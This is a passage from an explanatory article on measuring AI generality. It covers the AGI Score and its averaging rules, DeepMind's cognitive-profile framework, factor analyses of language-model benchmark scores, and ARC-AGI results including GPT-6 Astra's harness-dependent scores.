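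Dividing a project into subtasks can be the hardest part of it. Ngo mentions Fermat's last theorem as a project that took people much longer than a year. Mathematicians eventually proved it by establishing part of a conjecture about elliptic curves, but they took more than three centuries to discover that this would be enough. A system could beat people at every subtask that takes them less than a year and still not know which ones to attempt.

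## The AGI Score: general intelligence as ten cognitive abilities

A time horizon shows roughly how long a task a model can handle, but not which cognitive weakness makes it fail at longer ones. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed testing cognitive abilities one by one. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It expresses this as a percentage called the AGI Score, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

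### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving many people a wide range of tests and then using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests by how people's scores vary together. If people who are good at memorising word lists also tend to be good at remembering pairs of names and faces, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability.

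After about a century of such studies, the theory has three levels. The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, and the middle level consists of broad abilities, such as visual processing. The top level is a single general factor, which reflects the finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has written much of the recent work on it, is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

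The AGI Score uses only the two lower levels. In humans, tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems predict performance on many other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say this might not hold for AI, so they give every broad ability the same weight.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

| Ability | Some of what the tests require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
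| Reading and writing | Finding typos in a long document, writing an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding the rule behind a pattern, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list, answering questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or phone number days later | 0 | 0 |
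| Long-term memory retrieval | Quickly listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Captioning images, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks and gives examples, but it isn't a fixed benchmark. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but two graders can give the same model different scores.

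Some of the required standards are demanding. For general science knowledge, a system needs the top grade in two of three subjects on exams that American high-school students take for college credit. For one part of reasoning, it has to solve Raven's matrices, which are grids of shapes with one piece missing. The authors keep two private sets of these puzzles and score systems against people. A system gets no points if it scores below the human median, one point if it scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two if it scores higher. It takes the test once with the patterns described in words and once with pictures, for up to four points, of which GPT-5 got two.

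A system can score zero on part of the test even if it has some of the ability being tested. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, for example, it has to be proficient at every skill in the group, including mental rotation, reading charts and telling the time from clock hands. A model that could read most charts but failed at rotation would score zero.

### The zero for long-term memory storage

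To test long-term storage, the grader teaches the system something new, such as a limerick, an invented cipher or the hobbies of fictional characters. The system then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, or a week's worth in some tests. Afterward, the grader asks about the material in a new session, so that the system can't reread the earlier conversation. The system also can't use external tools such as internet search. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of this ability.

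Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction. Developers often work around it by putting large amounts of text, such as a whole codebase, into the model's context window, the text it can process at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say this one is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

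*Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* (2026), a position paper, makes the stronger claim that long-term planning and metacognition depend on explicit memory. GPT-5 earned the full point for planning without any long-term storage, but the tests use problems that fit easily in one session, such as arranging a 14-day trip to three cities. We can't learn much from this result about planning over months.

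### What the averaging rule does to GPT-5

The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, so strengths in some abilities make up for weaknesses in others. Other averaging rules give very different results for the same ten scores. The last column of this table shows a hypothetical GPT-5 that differs only in having earned a single point for storage, for example by remembering a phone number.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with one storage point |
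|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Each rule for combining the ten scores hides something important. The arithmetic mean barely changes when a model gains its first long-term memory. The geometric mean and the minimum give GPT-5 and GPT-4 the same score, although GPT-5 is at least as good at all ten abilities and better at seven. The geometric mean then rises by 49 points if the model remembers a single phone number.

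Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that uses a whole family of averages. For *n* scores *s*ᵢ, the generalized mean is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* goes to minus infinity. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point higher than the total above.

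The zeros are a problem here too, because a single zero makes the result zero whenever *p* is zero or less. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one billionth would have given about 8%, and using 1% would have given about 39%. No memory test could measure the difference between a millionth and a billionth. The overall score of 24% depends less on this choice, since nearly all of it comes from values of *p* above zero, where a zero lowers the mean without making it zero.

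Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. It is hard to see why these percentages should agree, because an easier set of puzzles would have produced scores closer to 58%.

His better argument is that abilities depend on each other. In people, weak working memory limits reasoning, so a severe weakness in one ability can hold back the others. How far this applies depends on the work. Learning a job over several months needs long-term storage, but answering a mathematics question doesn't. The arithmetic mean suits work in which each task needs only one ability, and the minimum suits work in which every task needs all ten, but most real work is somewhere in between.

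Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storage, and recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

### Scores after GPT-5

In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no 2026 model had an official score. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, gave a 50% chance that some model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

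According to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI is coming in 2028"), the forecast is based on the view that continual learning is the only gap that needs a research breakthrough, and that ordinary research and engineering should close the others. For example, some smaller companies were already ahead of the leading labs on voice. A model with no long-term storage can't score above 90%, and reaching 95% requires at least half marks for storage, so the forecast depends largely on progress in memory.

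Researchers have worked on memory since then, but *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that memory remains largely external to the model. Typically, separate software stores information and feeds it back to the model when needed. Whether that should count depends on what a test of AI is meant to measure.

Filling in the missing scores from other benchmarks would also be a mistake, as would treating an untested ability as a zero rather than an unknown. When the AGI Society reviewed the evidence on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, it separated direct tests from estimates, results for earlier systems and abilities with no comparable test, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*.

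### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that also has ten faculties but doesn't combine them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. Mathematics isn't a separate faculty, and general knowledge counts as memory. Burnell and colleagues leave speed to be measured separately because it depends partly on hardware.

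Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier measures, including the AGI Score, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose testing each system on a wide range of tasks that developers haven't seen, with an independent party checking the tasks and the results. A large sample of people, representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States), would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.

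The resulting profile shows what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. This is easier to interpret than a share of test points, such as GPT-5's 57%, which doesn't mean that GPT-5 beats 57% of people. *A Definition of AGI* says that a score of 100% would require mastery beyond what a college degree implies.

Being above the median in all ten faculties is also uncommon. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would achieve it. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the figure would be one in eleven. A system that met this standard would therefore be more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

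Some of the averaging problem remains even without a total, because each faculty still needs a score that combines several tasks, and the framework leaves the method open. For example, attention might include staying focused on a goal and noticing an unexpected change, and someone has to decide whether strength in one makes up for weakness in the other.

So far, the framework is mainly a plan. Its published profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and there are few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

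### Ignoring the mechanism and testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes, not how it does so, which lets them compare systems with very different designs. For memory, for example, they ask how much information a system can keep track of, how accurately and for how long. They don't divide memory into short-term and long-term, because those are mechanisms of the human brain that an AI might not share.

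*A Definition of AGI* also proposes testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing a model alone would also be a poor guide to how it performs in use, when it has those tools.

The drawback is that a model can seem more intelligent because someone has built better software around it. Burnell and colleagues compare this to deciding that a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one puzzle benchmark with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between moves, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Tools can also change what a test measures. A system that can search the internet during a history test doesn't need to remember any history.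 Burnell and colleagues think testers will have to settle this case by case, and that the people a system is compared with should at least get the same tools.

The two frameworks could therefore rate the same product differently. Suppose an assistant saves notes after each conversation and reads them before the next one. DeepMind's approach counts the notes as part of the system, so the assistant could do well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably consider the notes another contortion. DeepMind's view is more useful for choosing an assistant, as long as the notes work, while Hendrycks and colleagues' view is better for predicting where the assistant will fail, such as when it has to learn a skill that is hard to write down.

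In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level results, which they call the "ascription fallacy". Their main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments and presented as a step toward a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues found that, on one standard decision task, language models without this training could come close to Centaur's fit to human behaviour when only given information about the task, so a good fit is poor evidence that a model thinks as people do.

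DeepMind's framework doesn't claim that machines think as people do, so it avoids the fallacy in its plain form. But how a machine solves a task still affects how far the result generalises. When a person solves twenty logic puzzles, we expect them to solve a twenty-first because we know roughly how people reason. A machine might have used a shortcut that works only for those twenty. Testing it on unseen tasks in varied formats reduces this risk, but can't cover every situation in which someone might use the system.

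### Do human categories fit machines?

The most serious objection to the AGI Score is that its categories come from differences between people. Factor analysis groups two skills together if the same people tend to be good at both, but a machine that is good at one may not be good at the other. The method can also miss abilities that all healthy adults have to the same degree, because it relies on differences in their scores.

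GPT-5's profile partly supports this objection. In on-the-spot reasoning, it got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe, but none for adapting to a sorting rule that changes without warning. In auditory processing, it got full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm. However, coarse scoring exaggerates such gaps, and showing which abilities vary together across machines requires statistical tests on many models.

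Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Their goal is to define human-level AI, so a list of human abilities is a reasonable checklist even if machines are organised differently. This argument is convincing for a system that passes every test, because it would score 100% however the tests were grouped.

How the abilities are grouped changes the score of a system that passes only some of the tests. Merging the three memory abilities into one, and weighting the resulting eight abilities equally, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65%. Its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 58%, because the zero for memory storage would be averaged with the other two memory scores. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights avoid assuming that the abilities most important in people are also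 the most important in machines, but each ability's weight still depends on how many are on the list.

DeepMind's categories are less exposed to the objection because they also draw on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. A patient who loses one ability but keeps another is more direct evidence that the two are separate than a correlation across healthy people. But this evidence is still about human brains. Burnell and colleagues say that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI, and that AI already has abilities people lack, such as perceiving with LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers.

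The framework adapts the list of abilities to AI in at least one place. It includes text perception as a separate kind of perception because language models receive text directly as tokens, while people take it in through their eyes or fingertips. It requires an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person reading it would.

Burnell and colleagues expect to revise the categories as evidence comes in. They think a system with a significant weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but say researchers still need to test this. If weak scores for attention or metacognition did not predict such failures, those categories would be less useful for assessing machines, even if they describe people well.

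## Factor analysis of benchmark scores: how many dimensions AI ability has

*A Definition of AGI* took its ten abilities from studies of people. In machines, the same abilities might group differently, or they might rise and fall together so closely that one number would describe a model almost as well as ten. Several researchers have investigated this by collecting many language models' scores on many benchmarks and checking which scores vary together.

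### Spearman's general factor

The general factor at the top of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, explains why people's scores on different cognitive tests correlate.

Principal component analysis is one way to measure how well a single number can summarise scores on several tests. It replaces the scores with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible, and the second captures as much as possible of what remains.

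Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. If each test is rescaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 2. The first component is proportional to the sum of the two scores and has a variance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The second is proportional to their difference and has a variance of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The first component therefore accounts for 1.8/2, or 90%, of the variance.

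That percentage makes the scores look closer to one-dimensional than they are. Even two unrelated tests would give 50%. If scores follow a normal distribution, two tests with a correlation of 0.8 still rank about one pair of test-takers in five in opposite orders.

The percentage also depends on the number of tests. If *K* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component's share is

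(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With five tests, a correlation of 0.8 gives 84%, and unrelated tests give 20%.

### A summary or a cause

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of *g*. One is a statistical summary, the first component of a set of test scores. The other is a real capacity in the test-taker, such as mental speed, that causes the scores to correlate. The statistical summary can exist without such a capacity.

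A theory that Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 shows how test scores can correlate without a general ability. Suppose people have 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 80 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 64 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 64/80, or 0.8. The first component of two such tests will account for about 90% of the variance, as before.

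The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that two different and diverse sets of tests produce *g* factors (summaries of performance across tests) that rank people in much the same way. It also says that the cause of the correlations between tests is still unknown.

### Language models as test-takers

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) examined 591 language models on 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and common-sense reasoning. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and removed near-copies that might have inflated the correlations. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, versus 40% to 50%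 in people.

The researchers had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor (a correlation of 0.54).

Part of the difference between models and people may come from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired, so their scores contain less random error. The tests were also quite similar, and none covered spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. Ilić and Gignac therefore call what they found "artificial general ability" rather than AGI. They leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has picked up from its training.

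*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and gave this as a reason to build tests of more basic abilities.

### How much of the general factor is release date

Release date could make language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate, since newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

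Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, tested this with 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. He reports that 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score, though the counts in his appendix, 246 out of 546, give 45%. Only 19 models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). He calls his conclusions provisional because the samples are small.

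Across those 19 models, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. So release date inflates the general factor but doesn't explain all of it. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date also tends to be unusually good at programming.

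Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a similar analysis on newer data, a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. It had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The first component explained 79% of the variance. Adjusting for release date lowered a different quantity, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, from 74.5% to 59.6%.

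Before the analysis, Zhu set a drop of 15 points as the threshold for this hypothesis. The drop was 14.9 points, which Zhu reports as a failure. The 95% interval runs from −5 to 33 points, so the 0.1-point shortfall hardly matters. Zhu points out that removing the effect of date also removes real progress, since newer models have better data and training methods. The adjusted figure is more useful to someone choosing between models released in the same month.

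Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on its benchmarks. It similarly warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover models released over a wide range of dates. For example, GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025 would rank in the same order on almost any test.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

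The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to what happened when he divided the models by release date.

| Models released | Four benchmarks: first component | Number of models | Five benchmarks: first component | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 79% | 3 | – | – |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 92% | 8 | 92% | 7 |
| April – September 2024 | 80% | 7 | 77% | 7 |
| After September 2024 | 64% | 4 | – | – |

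He suggests that in 2023 all the labs took the same approach, training larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later they began to specialise. The last group includes reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The 64% means very little because it comes from four models. To check what chance alone could produce, Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark, which removed any real relationship between them, and recomputed the components thousands of times. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component of the shuffled data reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, this would happen much more often. He doesn't apply the check to the last group because it is too small, and he treats its two-factor structure only as a description.

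The evidence for the drop from 92% to 77% is better but still weak, because each group has only seven models. With four benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73, and a single correlation could easily change that much by chance in groups of this size. Ceiling effects could also contribute. Once most models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the remaining differences in their scores are small and partly random, so they correlate less with scores on other benchmarks.

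Krakauer also reports that adding DeepSeek V3 to the sample rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees. A rotation that small leaves the component almost unchanged, and it comes from a single unusual model, so it is weak evidence for Krakauer's suggestion that being "generally intelligent" came to mean something different.

### Reasoning, execution and "Claudiness"

To look for patterns beyond the general factor, Krakauer removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and found two clusters in the remaining correlations. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.59, and he calls this pair reasoning. School arithmetic and programming, which he calls execution, correlated at 0.53. Correlations between the two clusters were mostly negative, reaching −0.80 between school arithmetic and science. General knowledge belonged to neither cluster.

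Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which getting better at one thing makes a model worse at another. Much of the negative correlation is a side effect of the method. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark then has to be below it on others. If five quantities have equal variance and always sum to zero, their average correlation is −0.25 whatever the models are like, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

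But the method doesn't determine which pairs stay positively correlated, so the clusters may still be real. They also appear when Krakauer removes only the effect of release date. The correlation is then 0.90 within the execution pair and 0.86 within the reasoning pair, but 0.47 between school arithmetic and science. The reasoning cluster looks less stable over time. With the first component removed, the correlation between its two benchmarks is 0.92 in the 2023 to early 2024 group and 0.13 in the next group.

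Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses broader data, including tests of video understanding and computer use. The first component accounts for only about half the variance, but its large weights are all positive, so it still looks like general capability. A second component is borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if they are good at "agentic" tasks, which involve taking many steps with software, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

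The post describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so anything that raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that do many things, so developers pay to improve each one. Someone who believes in a single spark of generality would expect the deep world.

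Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic focused on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. As a better test, the post suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained for correlate with the general component. It's hard to know which benchmarks are unusual, though, because outsiders can't see what the models trained on.

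The number of dimensions also depends on the statistical rule for counting them. Zhu cites Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three factors in 29 language models, and Maimon and colleagues (2026), who found eight in 60. A common rule is to count every factor that explains more variance than a single test does. Krakauer and Zhu both use a stricter rule, which counts a factor only if it explains more variance than one from random data usually would, and neither finds a second factor.

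Zhu therefore added a test that doesn't depend on counting factors. It predicts one benchmark's scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks based on professional work and tool use, the average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variance. Three factors predicted 81% and improved predictions for most of the remaining benchmarks. The advantage reversed with another family of prediction methods, although those were less accurate overall. One number seems to capture most, but probably not all, of what distinguishes these models.

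### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number based on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It allows comparisons between models that took different tests, as long as enough tests overlap. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. The analysis estimates all three from the scores. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

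For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, so a model at that level should score about 50% on each. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML but 72% on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI has a steeper slope.

The formula assumes that ability has one dimension. A model with a higher *C* has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so it dominates every model below it, in the sense used in the five-domain example. The jagged system and the even generalist could not both fit this formula, because each is better than the other at something, which the index would count as noise.

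Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a general ECI of 155 that does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160.

### Why correlation is not breadth

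A general factor describes differences between models, while generality, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure it, is about what one model can do.

Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on each of four tests, and all of them score zero on a fifth. The four tests correlate perfectly, and the first component accounts for all of the variance. The fifth test contributes nothing because its scores don't vary. The best model outscores the other two on four tests but still can't do what the fifth one measures. Roughly this happens with long-term memory storage in the AGI Score, where both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got zero. Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness in an ability that nobody tests. For example, the tests that Ilić and Gignac used could not have shown that every model was very bad at rotating shapes.

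The first component can also be weak when every model does well at everything. If many models all score about 90 on each of five tests, and the small differences between them are unrelated across tests, the first component explains only about 20% of the variance. So even if Krakauer is right that the general factor weakened in 2024, models may not have become less general. Between the two groups where the first component fell from 92% to 77% of the variance, average scores on his five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%.

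These studies also cover only language models, which developers generally build to do many kinds of tasks. AlphaZero and AlphaFold can't take the tests. Adding a chess benchmark and a few hundred chess programs that scored zero on everything else would probably make chess correlate negatively with the other benchmarks. The scores would then no longer show a general factor in Spearman's sense, even though the language models were the same.

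## GPT-6 Astra and the ARC-AGI tests: whether a frontier model is general

The benchmark scores behind a general factor measure what a model can do, not how it learned to do it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can use enough training data or hand-written rules to make a system extremely good at one task without making it better at anything else. AlphaZero, for example, played 44 million practice games of chess. A person who became equally strong after a few thousand games would have learned far more from each one.

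Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test how well a system learns. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the newest version, and OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, did not agree that the score showed AGI had arrived.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some details, each task adds this much to a system's score:

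*w* · *G* / (*P* + *E*)

*G* is how much the test situations differ from the ones the system learned from. *P* is how much of the solution the system had from the start, *E* is how much relevant information it received while learning, and *w* is how much the task matters. The final score is an average over many tasks.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with *w* = 1 and *G* = 0.5, and both start with *P* = 0.1. If the first needed *E* = 0.4 and the second needed *E* = 0.9, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.5, so the first is twice as efficient.

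A huge table of precomputed answers could score well on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it gets very little credit on Chollet's, because the answers count as prior knowledge. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet defines his quantities in terms of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights.

Chollet also ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up every position doesn't generalise, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as recognising cats in new photographs. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers didn't foresee, as a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that have only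 abstract similarities to earlier ones, as people do.

Chollet also thinks it matters whether the developers had seen the task. If they knew about it and built in a solution, as Deep Blue's designers did with chess, the system's success mostly shows the developers' intelligence.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In one of the public puzzles, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. In the second grid, every black area that the green lines completely enclose turns yellow, while areas with a gap in their outline stay black. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and must produce the matching second grid, with every square correct.

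Solving this puzzle requires understanding what a closed shape is, but no language or school knowledge. Chollet limited the puzzles to such basic concepts, including objects, counting and simple geometry, so that people and machines would start with similar prior knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are not public, so memorising answers doesn't help.

However, all the puzzles share a format, so a developer could generate millions of similar ones and train a model on them until it was good at ARC puzzles in general. A high score would then show something closer to local generalisation, even though every test puzzle was new.

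ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. One game, tu93, is like a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning.

The score depends on how the number of actions a player takes compares with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. It reports that humans can solve every game, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A model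 that scores 50% may therefore perform about as well as an ordinary person.

### Scores on the three versions

Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, followed in March 2025. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24.0% on the private puzzles at a cost of 20 cents each, according to ARC Prize. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and early scores were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

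Scores then rose very quickly. These are some of the entries in ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
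| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

By November, models from three companies had scored above 97% on every ARC-AGI test except ARC-AGI-2, so the ARC-AGI-3 games no longer distinguish the leading models from each other. They still distinguish those models from others that are nearly as good at the grid puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, is only two points behind GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1 but more than 97 points behind on ARC-AGI-3.

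One explanation is that these models learned to solve grid puzzles without learning to explore an unfamiliar environment. Another is that some of the gap comes from the harness, the software around the model. The list of results doesn't show which harness produced each score, and the choice of harness made a large difference for Astra.

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on its Semi-Private games, which it does not publish. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models.

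OpenAI had investigated the Standard harness in July, after its previous top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

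OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning from earlier turns and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's tests of Astra found a similar effect.

Those tests covered six levels of reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, including "none". With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. The gap between the harnesses shrank from about 80 points to 36 when Astra could reason more before each move.

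The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, since both scores came from the Standard harness. The model alone therefore accounts for a gain of about 55 points in two months. Much of the reporting instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

### Is the model general, or the whole system?

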